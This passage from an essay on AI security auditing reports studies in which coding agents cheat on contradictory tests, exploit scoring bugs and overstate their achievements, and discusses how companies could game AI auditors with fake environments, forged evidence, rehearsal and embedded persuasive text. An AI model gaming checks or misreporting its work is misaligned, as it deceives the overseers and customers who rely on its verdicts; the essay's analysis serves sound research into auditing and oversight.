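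*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark has broken test files in 54 of its 348 project tasks with one wrong answer and in 66 of its 348 with contradictory tests. These files cannot account for the main result, because even if GPT-5 had "cheated" on all 54 broken tasks with one wrong answer, its cheating rate on the others in that set would still be about 72%.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and point out faulty tests. Another model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time with the strict prompt. In the software projects, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when agents could hand a task to a human and stop, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The equivalent for an AI auditor would be allowing it to report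 "cannot determine" instead of pass or fail. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but an auditor can't work without seeing the checks.

The evaluator METR observed similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked, the models answered that users did not want this, so misunderstanding was not the cause. Asking for honest work doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a comparison in which the rate of reward hacking rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

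METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers work closer to auditing, because it includes tasks where agents cannot steadily improve a measurable score. On these tasks, agents made critical errors, found excuses for doing easier versions of the work and overstated what they had achieved. An auditor that behaved this way might read a supplier's backup policy but report that it had tested the backups. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that tried to learn how an evaluation scored them and to trick its scorer.

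#### Would auditing agents do the same?

It is plausible that AI auditors aim at passing checks rather than at security, because audits also have a stand-in for their goal. The developer can count answered checks and finished reports far more easily than prevented breaches. As in METR's tests, the agent also describes its own work.

But the comparison is uncertain because coding agents could see whether their tests had passed and try again, while an AI auditor usually gets no such signal about its verdicts. Across all the models, allowing repeated attempts raised the cheating rate on contradictory project tasks from 33% to 38%.

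To score well, a coding agent must turn a fail into a pass, while an auditor can finish its report with either verdict. We should therefore expect rewarding finished reports to produce careless verdicts, but not necessarily lenient ones. Verdicts would become lenient if a fail made more work for the agent, which would have to document the finding and answer the company's objections, or if the agent's developer wanted to keep audited companies happy.

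### An experiment with paired cases

To settle the question, a researcher needs cases in which the result of the check doesn't match the system's security. These cases would come in pairs, each containing two versions of a company that differ in one fact about security but get the same result on the check.

In one pair, both versions refuse remote root logins, so both pass the check. Administrators in the secure version have personal accounts with two-factor login, while those in the insecure version share an account with a guessable password. In another pair, neither version enforces the framework's rule that staff change their passwords every 90 days, so both fail the check. The secure version has long passwords and two-factor login, while the insecure version has short passwords and no second factor. A penetration tester would confirm beforehand that the insecure versions can be broken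 into and that the secure ones withstand the same attack.

The auditor would examine each version in a fresh session, with no hint about what to look for. It would report the result of the check and then recommend whether the hospital should accept or reject the supplier. The recommendation is what reveals its aim, since even an auditor that cares only about security has to report a failed check truthfully. These are the expected shares of rejected suppliers:

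| Case | Auditor tracks checks | Auditor tracks security | Auditor guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes, system secure | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Check passes, system insecure | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Check fails, system secure | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Check fails, system insecure | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An auditor that guesses could accept nearly every supplier rather than reject half of them, as Mistral did with its policies. It would then have the same low figure in all four rows.

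A real auditor would probably fall between these patterns. Suppose it rejects 5%, 30%, 80% and 95% of the suppliers, in the order of the table. Failing the check raises the rejection rate by 75 points for secure suppliers (from 5% to 80%) and by 65 for insecure ones (from 30% to 95%), an average of 70. Being insecure raises the rate by 25 points for suppliers that pass the check and by 15 for those that fail, an average of 20. This auditor responds to security, but much more to the check. With 50 cases in each row, the 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so a serious test would need several hundred cases.

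The low figure for security could still mean that the auditor was unable to find the flaws. To check, the researcher would show it the insecure systems again and ask how an attacker could get in. Suppose the auditor had rejected only 30% of the insecure systems that passed their checks, but now finds the way in for 80% of them. That would show it had the skill to find most of the flaws but had not used it. The researcher could then test each of the three causes by repeating the experiment with different training, deadlines or rules of evidence.

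The closest existing study, by Sadhu and colleagues, changes the rule and keeps the case the same. It can show that a verdict doesn't depend on the rule, but not whether it depends on security instead.

### Reading every record

AI auditors could also be better than people at finding flaws that a checklist misses, because they have time to read everything, while human auditors often test a sample. Suppose the payroll supplier granted access rights 1,000 times last year, ten of them without approval. An auditor who picks 25 grants at random has a 78% chance of seeing none of the ten. An agent that reads all 1,000 and overlooks one bad grant in ten would find about nine. But an agent that makes the same mistake every time, such as treating every request as an approval, could miss all ten.

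Models can handle the volume of checks. Negi and colleagues' models produced 26,784 verdicts on one ordinary computer, and Muth and Margraf's agents went through all 3,497 requirements. But checking everything doesn't make up for inaccurate verdicts, and GPT-4.1 disagreed with the answer key on two thirds of those requirements.

There is some evidence that agents notice things outside the expected list. When Muth and Margraf's agents made an inventory of RecPlast's systems, rooms and business processes, one model listed 188 items, compared with 134 on the agency's list. The extra items all appeared in the company's documents. An auditor the researchers interviewed welcomed such additions, because inventories often leave out connected devices such as robot vacuum cleaners. However, the same model found only 57% of the items on the agency's list.

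Results on cloud and server settings are also mixed. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) found that a language model identified more Kubernetes misconfigurations than several rule-based scanners, and attributes this to the model's ability to recognise complex patterns that fixed rules overlook. It compared the total number each tool identified, so false alarms may account for part of the lead. *IntelliSA* (2026) examined code that sets up servers automatically and found that 58% of a rule-based scanner's warnings were false alarms. A language model raised fewer false alarms but missed a substantial share of the real flaws.

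None of these studies gave an agent access to a whole company and recorded whether it pursued a suspicion that no check had raised.

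## What happens when the audited company pays for the audit?

In most security audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor that reports many flaws therefore risks losing a customer. In the best experiment on this conflict, with pollution auditors in India, the usual arrangement produced many false reports. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports fell by about 80% and the factories polluted less.

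That experiment tested human auditors, and none of the other evidence on this conflict shows how AI auditors behave. But an AI auditor belongs to a vendor or audit firm that needs to keep its customers and decides how strict the AI should be.

The hospital wants the audit to show whether its staff's bank details will be safe with the payroll supplier, while the supplier wants to sign the contract. Suppose a careful auditor charges $20,000 and finds a server without two-factor login, which delays the contract by two months. A cheaper auditor charges $8,000 and would not have checked that server. The hospital receives a similar report either way, so even a supplier with excellent security has little reason to pay for the careful audit.

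Other pressures favour strict audits. An accounting firm can lose its licence, and some companies want to find their flaws. An auditor's reputation may also suffer if its customers keep having breaches, but only if somebody connects the breaches with the auditor.

### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means looking for the auditor most likely to give a pass. An early version appeared in the payment card industry, where merchants had to pass quarterly scans under PCI DSS and could choose among 135 approved scanning vendors. An executive at one of them, WhiteHat Security, told Vaas (2007, *Security Experts*) that some customers wanted to argue about the severity of their flaws because they needed a pass. "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily," the executive said.

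WhiteHat said its motive was to avoid having a customer hacked through a flaw it had missed. Its concern for its reputation therefore protected WhiteHat but did nothing for the shoppers whose card numbers the merchants held. An independent consultant told Vaas that merchants openly threatened to leave vendors that were "too tough".

The council that approved the vendors replied that it put their scanning tools through a demanding test. It also said it did not investigate breaches, so a vendor that passed an insecure merchant had little to fear from the council afterwards. This evidence comes from interviews rather than counts, and a strict vendor has a commercial reason to call its rivals lax. The consultant also thought PCI DSS was improving security overall. Still, the account shows that automation does not remove the conflict of interest, because the vendor, which the merchant pays, decides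 which flaws the scanner looks for and how severely it rates them.

Shopping can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes are independent. A company that keeps trying new auditors until one passes it has this chance of success after *n* attempts:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a company has a 10% chance of passing each audit and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. A company is unlikely to pay for twenty human audits to get one pass, but it might run an AI auditor twenty times if each run costs a few dollars. Customers could protect themselves by asking to see the result of every attempt.

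### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. A private firm audited each factory in the trial, visiting three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney smoke, and then reported to the factory and the regulator.

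Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while honest measurements at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings.

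The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes.

| Change | How it worked | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that firm | Factories shopping for a lenient auditor |
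| Payment from a central pool | Every audit paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Fees that depend on the result or don't cover the work |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later | Auditors inventing numbers |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Auditors having nothing to gain from careful work |

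A 20% chance of a back-check is more of a deterrent than it sounds, because the risk accumulates across audits. If back-checks are independent, an auditor who falsified ten audits would have only an 11% chance of escaping all of them (0.8¹⁰).

#### The fall in false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Readings in that range are low enough to pass but not so low that they look suspicious.

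The pattern held for all the pollutants combined. The last row of the table below is a rough estimate from the other figures, and it assumes that auditors reported no clean readings as violations.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
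| Share of violations the auditors missed or hid | about 65% | about 14% |

Factories knew the date of the audit under both the old and the new rules, but auditors reported far more violations under the new ones. So advance notice alone probably doesn't explain why the college's later readings were higher than the auditors'. Some factories may still have run their filters only on the day of the audit, in which case the auditor's reading would have been accurate.

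In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules, where the factory did not pay the auditor and somebody might repeat the auditor's work. The same firms were more truthful under these rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

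The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy may have made a difference, because when it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped relative to the amount reported under the old ones. But this compares one year with another, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can accept a higher fee and keep inventing them. An auditor assigned at random still cannot do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs.

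#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' pollution. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

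The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which became less dirty but often stayed over the limit, so a customer who looked only at passes and fails would have missed most of the benefit. The pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

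### What carries over to security audits

The Gujarat trial used random assignment, which studies of breaches lack. Liu's research on financial auditors suggested that closer examination leads to fewer data breaches, but the regulator did not choose at random which auditors to inspect first. In Gujarat, factories were randomly assigned to get the more truthful audits, and those factories ended up polluting less, even though their auditors had reported more pollution.

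SOC 2 audits have the same basic conflict of interest. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor, and they thought the problem existed in all of them. But the size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over, because regulators, auditors and factories there all agreed before the trial that the reports were unreliable, which left plenty of room for improvement. If SOC 2 auditors already miss or hide far fewer than 65% of violations, the same changes would achieve less.

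Back-checks are also harder in security. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. A second auditor can just as easily check whether a server accepts root logins, but will find it harder to repeat a judgement that managers review access rights carefully enough. If the two auditors disagree about a setting, the first may still have been right, because the company may have changed it between visits.

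Enforcement also differs. In Gujarat the regulator received every report and could close a factory. A SOC 2 report goes to the audited company, which shows it to customers. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that it is unclear who checks these reports when private companies use them to win contracts. The hospital can refuse to sign, but it cannot fine the supplier or bar its auditor from practising. Without a serious penalty for bad results, companies might change less in response to truthful reports.

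A company may learn from an honest security audit that, for example, a forgotten server is open to the internet. It would often want to fix that even without a penalty, because a breach would hurt it too.

Random assignment would probably be easiest in a scheme that already has a central organiser, such as Cyber Essentials. Changing auditors every year could be wasteful, because each new one has to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this learning is expensive. With AI auditors, payments for accuracy would have to go to the vendor, since the vendor decides how to train and instruct the agent.

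### The allegations against Delve

The conflict drew wide attention in 2026 because of Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. The company marketed itself as using AI and quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On 18 March an anonymous post accused it of faking compliance, Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* for the business magazine *Inc.* Delve denies the accusation, which is not a finding by a court or regulator.

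In *Delve*, the anonymous DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with people at several others. They began investigating after customers received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports.

The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. By the post's count, which Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* repeats, 493 of 494 reports shared the same text. The post also alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work.

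Parts of the post describe ordinary commercial pressure. According to the post, Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit, then $13,000, insisting that it would lose money if it went any lower. When the customer seriously considered a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, the price raises the question of whether anyone could do the work for that amount, though a start-up may also sell at a loss to win customers.

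The author also admits that the customer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. If the account is true, the customer was partly a victim, but it was also willing to buy a fast pass.

#### Delve's replies

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company does not issue audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates that customers have to review and finish. It also says similar wording is to be expected when many companies use the same set of controls.

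Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that auditors "next" test the controls, which is close to what the post describes. Giving customers a draft can be proper, because the audited company's management provides the system description in a SOC 2 report. The dispute is over whether the drafts already contained the auditors' tests and conclusions. If they did, the independent testing that followed could hardly have influenced those conclusions.

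In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve alleges that an attacker bought its product under false pretences, stole data and used it for a smear campaign. Delve also says that it had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. The company removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that touched audit work. In another statement, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. The results could help settle the matter, especially if Delve published how often the new auditors disagreed with the old ones.

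The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has since dropped the company, according to The Tech, but that business decision does not establish that the allegations are true. IANS Research warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on the certifications may face legal consequences if the certifications are flawed.

#### What the case says about AI

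The case is weak evidence about AI auditors, because the post says Delve's product was "practically devoid of any real AI" and that customers mostly clicked through pre-filled forms and uploaded screenshots. Delve disputes this, citing more than 600 automated tests and an AI that completed 70% of a security questionnaire. Even by Delve's account, the software prepared evidence and licensed auditors made the judgements. At most, the case shows demand for fast, cheap passes, which vendors of real AI auditors will also face.

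Breaches at Delve's customers would not settle the question either. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers, and at the 1.2% yearly breach rate that Liu found among American public companies, about 20 of them would have a breach in a typical year whoever audited them. Start-ups may have a different rate, so the useful comparison would be with similar start-ups that used other auditors.

### How cheap audits could make the conflict worse

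Accountants had voiced similar concerns before the post appeared. In February 2026, the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, published *Promises of "fast and easy" threaten SOC credibility*, in which the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group said there were signs that "fast and easy" audits "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". Auditors told the magazine that the new tools make audits more efficient, but they worried that vendors' marketing pushes firms to cut corners to compete with those that produce reports in bulk.

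The chair is a partner at an audit firm, so cheaper competitors threaten the chair's business as well as the quality of audits. But the concern is not new. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an earlier alert in which the AICPA warned that an audit may fall below professional standards if the auditor relies too heavily on information from such tools.

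Suppose the payroll supplier's compliance dashboard shows a green mark beside "backups tested" because an employee uploaded a document with that title. An auditor working for a low fee might copy the green mark into the report without opening the document or asking for the log of a restored backup. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that dashboard figures can mislead without a sound risk assessment, although KPMG sells the more expensive kind of audit and could benefit from that warning.

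Software vendors also bring audit firms business, so an auditor may want to please the vendor as well as the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns that an auditor might give in to pressure from a vendor or be swayed by a fee arrangement with it. The conflict is greater when one company owns both the software and the audit firm. Linford & Co's *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* asks whether such an auditor would tell a client that the software was faulty.

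In Gujarat, a fee below the cost of the measurements was a sign that something was wrong. An AI agent may be able to run real tests for very little money, so customers could no longer use a low price to spot an audit that nobody carried out.

A vendor could also make its AI auditor lenient without intending to. Suppose it tests two versions. Customers of the stricter version receive an average of 20 findings, and 15% of these customers cancel. Customers of the other version receive an average of 12, and 5% cancel. A product manager who looks only at cancellations would choose the second version, perhaps believing that it raised fewer false alarms. That choice would affect every company that uses the product, whereas a lenient human auditor affects only their own clients. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has documented a vendor doing it.

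### How cheap audits could help

Cheap AI audits could also weaken the conflict by letting the hospital pay for its own audits of suppliers. If it has 100 suppliers, a second audit of each would cost $1.5 million in total at $15,000 per audit, but $50,000 if an AI auditor could do each one for $500. The hospital could also follow the Gujarat design and check 20 suppliers at random for $10,000. The second auditor would then work for the party that wants to know the truth, and the first auditor would know that somebody might repeat its tests.

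The accounting profession already has a weaker back-check called peer review, in which accountants examine another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes plans to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 audits early and give them more guidance from 1 June 2026. According to CertPro, the AICPA also encourages reviewers to examine several audits at firms that produce many. A firm that does badly may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished audits. But firms know when a peer review is coming, whereas Gujarat's auditors could not predict which readings the colleges would repeat.

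AI might also reduce the temptation to cut corners by making thorough work cheaper. In a session description for an accountants' conference (AICPA, 2026), a vendor proposes that software examine every item of evidence instead of a sample and pass the exceptions to a person. This is a sales pitch, and it gives no error rates. If it works, an auditor under pressure on fees could test 1,000 access approvals instead of 25.

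The hospital's second auditor needs access to the supplier's systems, which many suppliers will resist giving unless the contract requires it. The second auditor must also make different mistakes from the first. If each misses 20% of flaws independently, both will miss 4%, but if they miss the same flaws, the second audit adds nothing. Two auditors built on the same language model may well share many blind spots, so the hospital should choose one built on a different model from the supplier's auditor.

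## How could audited companies game an AI auditor?

A company could give the auditor access to a cleaner system than the one it uses, fix the real system just for the audit, forge evidence, or practise on the same AI auditor until it passes. Companies could do all of this with human auditors too, but AI makes forging evidence, and especially practising, much cheaper.

The evidence below comes from a legal case about a self-reported score and from experiments with loan documents, receipts, photographs and research papers. None of the studies tested an AI agent auditing a company's security. The evidence shows how gaming an AI auditor could work, but not how often companies do it.

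### Showing the auditor the wrong system

An AI auditor tests only the systems that a company connects it to. A payroll supplier could build a demonstration copy of its service with every setting correct, give the auditor access to the copy, and keep running a hospital's payroll on neglected servers. The auditor's results would be accurate for the copy but wouldn't cover the servers that the hospital relies on.

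The US government accused the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and its research corporation of giving the Department of Defense a false cybersecurity score. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued in 2022 under a law that lets private persons sue on the government's behalf, and the government joined the suit in August 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the defendants submitted a score of 98 for the whole campus in December 2020. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and that the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, not any system that would hold defence information.

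The government also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the military had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software until December 2021. It said submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts.

In September 2025 the research corporation agreed to pay $875,000, including $201,250 for the two whistleblowers. The settlement resolves "allegations only", and no court has determined liability, so it does not establish that the score was false. *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (Report on Research Compliance, 2025) describes the sum as far below what people expected from earlier settlements, one of which was $1.25 million, but a low payment doesn't show that the allegations were wrong. No AI auditor was involved, and the dispute began with insiders who knew which systems existed.

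An auditor without inside knowledge can start from the customer's data. The hospital could add an invented employee to its live payroll and ask the auditor to find the record. If the record isn't in the database the auditor examined, the supplier probably showed the auditor the wrong database. The supplier could defeat this test by copying live data into the demonstration system every night, so the auditor should also look for signs of real use, such as hundreds of hospital staff logging in on payday. Even then, the test confirms only that one database is real and won't reveal a copy of the data on a developer's laptop.

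### Repairing the system for the audit

A company can also show the auditor the right system but change its settings for the audit. Suppose the payroll supplier's administrators find remote root login useful. They turn it off for the two weeks of the audit and back on afterwards. Unlike drift, this is deliberate, but in both cases the auditor sees a setting that was correct on the day it checked.

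Unannounced checks make gaming an audit harder, as they did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. If a security setting is wrong for 50 weeks of the year, a single check on a random day has a 96% chance of finding it wrong. A company that breaks the rule only occasionally is harder to catch, but more checks improve the odds. If the setting is wrong one day in ten, twelve random checks a year have a 72% chance of catching it, and 52 have a 99.6% chance. A human auditor could hardly visit 52 times a year, but an AI auditor with permanent access could check every week for little money.

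The checks work only if the company can't predict them. If the auditor has to ask for access each time, the company can repair the setting before granting it. Permanent read-only access removes that warning, and the system's change log may show that someone switched the setting back and forth. Some controls have no setting to check. If managers are supposed to review access rights every quarter, for example, the auditor has to rely on a record that the company made.

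### Forging the evidence

If the payroll supplier never held those reviews, a language model could write four sets of meeting records in a few minutes, with the right names, plausible disagreements and follow-up tasks. Employees could already forge such records by hand, but they needed much longer to keep the details consistent across dozens of documents.

Professional document reviewers can miss such forgeries. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 of one person's genuine financial documents, such as bank statements and pay stubs. AI coding agents replaced the name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. Three experienced reviewers each received one applicant's files. They knew to report doubts about authenticity but did not know that anyone had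 altered the files.

Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to a real edit. In all 14, the reviewer had noticed details that didn't match, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Reviewers also said some pages looked edited because of features that the genuine originals also had.

| Mismatched details in the file | Judgements | Judgements that noticed a real edit |
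|---|---|---|
| Within the file itself | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between this file and another | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The study is small, and each reviewer earned only $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 documents, so they may not have looked closely. They also received no genuine files, so their false alarm rate is unknown. Several of the researchers work for Scam.ai, a forgery detection company. Still, the middle row suggests that an AI auditor might catch mismatches a person would miss, because it could compare every account number in every file. The last row shows the limit of that approach, since a careful forger leaves no mismatches to find.

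An AI model has already beaten people at a similar task, detecting forged receipts. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) mixed 935 AI-generated receipts with 300 real ones. People were better at noticing visual oddities, but the best model, a version of Claude Sonnet, identified more of the forgeries because it added up the prices and found wrong totals. Results varied widely between models. Grok 4 caught nearly all the forgeries but also rejected 90% of the real receipts, while Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the forgeries.

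Forgers can easily correct wrong sums. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on a test in which a newer image model changed only small parts of a document, such as the total or the date. People identified those forgeries 50.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and AI models could not reliably spot them either.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found similar results with photographs. It tested 136 people and four AI models on real and generated pictures of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. People were right 65% of the time. The models never called a real picture fake, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and only 6% of those from the hardest image generator. Three specialised detection programs did worse, catching between 0% and 9%. An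 auditor shouldn't be this reluctant to call evidence fake, because although that protects honest companies, it lets most forgeries through.

Some accountants are less worried. One said in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* that no AI-made receipt had yet come along "that would genuinely fool me", but they wouldn't know if one already had. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) makes the stronger point that image models imitate the look of an identity card but not its physical security features, such as holograms. That is reassuring for banks that check passports, but meeting minutes and screenshots have no such features.

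#### Collecting evidence at its source

The better defence is to check evidence at its source rather than judge documents by how they look. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends comparing a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, and an AI auditor can work the same way. It can run `sshd -T` itself instead of accepting a picture of the output. It can also take the access reviews from the ticket system and use staff records to check whether the people named in the minutes worked there at the time. After the allegations against Delve, *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* (Curry, 2026) likewise advised companies never to rely on screenshots alone.

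However, the company usually controls the source as well. An administrator may be able to create a ticket today and date it last March.

Signed logs reveal such changes. Each new entry gets a fingerprint, a short code that the computer calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody alters the entry for 3 March, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The company could recalculate them all, so an outside party, such as the auditor, should receive the latest fingerprint every day. If the company then altered earlier entries, its fingerprints would no longer match the auditor's copies, and it would have to explain why.

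A signature shows who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was true. The supplier could record on 3 March that it had restored a backup when it hadn't. To fake a full year of records, though, it would have to start lying at the beginning of the audit period, because it couldn't invent them the week before the audit. Signed images have a further weakness. Tan and colleagues note that many image generators add no mark to their pictures, and that a forger can remove a mark by having another program lightly repaint the image.

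Companies can also put text meant to sway the AI auditor in the documents they submit, so the auditor should treat everything they supply as evidence, never as instructions.

### Practising until the auditor passes

Rehearsal means running an audit privately, changing something and running it again. Companies have long hired consultants for practice audits, but a consultant is not the auditor they will face, and a practice audit may take weeks. If a vendor sells the same AI auditor to audit firms and to the companies they audit, a company can practise overnight on an exact copy of that auditor. Unlike auditor shopping, rehearsal works even if there is only one auditor available.

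The arithmetic is the same as for auditor shopping. Suppose the payroll supplier has a disqualifying flaw, and each new version of its evidence has an independent 5% chance of getting a false pass. If the supplier tests 20 versions, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one passes, and the supplier can submit that one to the official audit. But if the auditor's mistakes depend only on the flaw itself, rewording the evidence won't help, and the chance stays at 5% however many versions the supplier tries.

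The truth is probably in between. Suppose wording can hide the flaw at only one in five flawed companies, and each version those companies submit has a 25% chance of passing. The average chance that a flawed company passes is still 5% on the first try, but with more tries it rises and levels off at 20%.

| How the auditor's errors behave | 1 version | 5 versions | 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite is a fresh chance | 5% | 23% | 64% |
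| Wording can hide one flaw in five | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| The same error repeats whatever the wording | 5% | 5% | 5% |

#### Does a private pass carry over?

Rehearsal also helps only if a version that passes in private passes again in the official audit. Studies of AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers, suggest that it usually would. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judges grade the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On one test, the main judge's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on items where its verdict ever changed. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the model's own majority verdict 93% to 99% of the time.

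A false pass is likely to be a close call, so it may not repeat. An auditor can therefore reduce false passes by always running a fresh official audit, instead of accepting a report from a private run, and by taking the majority verdict of several runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority of 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover a judge's long-run verdict with 95% probability. Evidence with a 25% chance of passing any one run has only about a 3% chance of passing most of 11 runs. But voting only guards against false passes that happen by chance. It won't stop wording that gets a false pass every time, and other companies can copy that wording.

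#### Learning from the auditor's feedback

A company can use the auditor's report to see what was wrong with its evidence and rewrite it accordingly. The best test of how much this helps comes from AI review of research papers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that submits a paper to an AI reviewer, picks out the recurring complaints, rewrites the paper and submits it again, for up to eight rounds. The system could change the abstract, introduction and discussion, but not the experiments, figures or results.

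Across three reviewer models, 75% of the papers gained at least one point out of ten, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Emphasising a paper's strengths worked better than answering criticisms, which often backfired. The reviewers sometimes treated discussing a weakness as equivalent to fixing it. The equivalent in a security audit would be passing a supplier that thoughtfully discusses the risk of untested backups but still doesn't test them.

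The result should carry over most to controls that an auditor judges from documents. Rewriting documents won't change the root-login setting that an auditor reads directly from a server. If that check is run honestly and on the right machine, the supplier can pass only by changing the setting, which removes the flaw.

#### Honest rehearsal

The argument for allowing rehearsal is that it can lead suppliers to fix real problems. Suppose a practice audit finds a forgotten file that permits root logins before an attacker does. The supplier corrects the file, tests the server again and passes, and the hospital's data is safer.

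AI feedback can improve real work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score of AI-written projects rose from 59% to 76% after rounds of grading and revision. The weakest writer gained 46 percentage points and one of the strongest gained 3. Some of the improvement came from extra time rather than feedback, since four of the seven writers came within three points of their final score when they had the larger budget from the start. The graders were also AI models, so we can't fully tell from the scores whether the projects got better or just suited the graders better.

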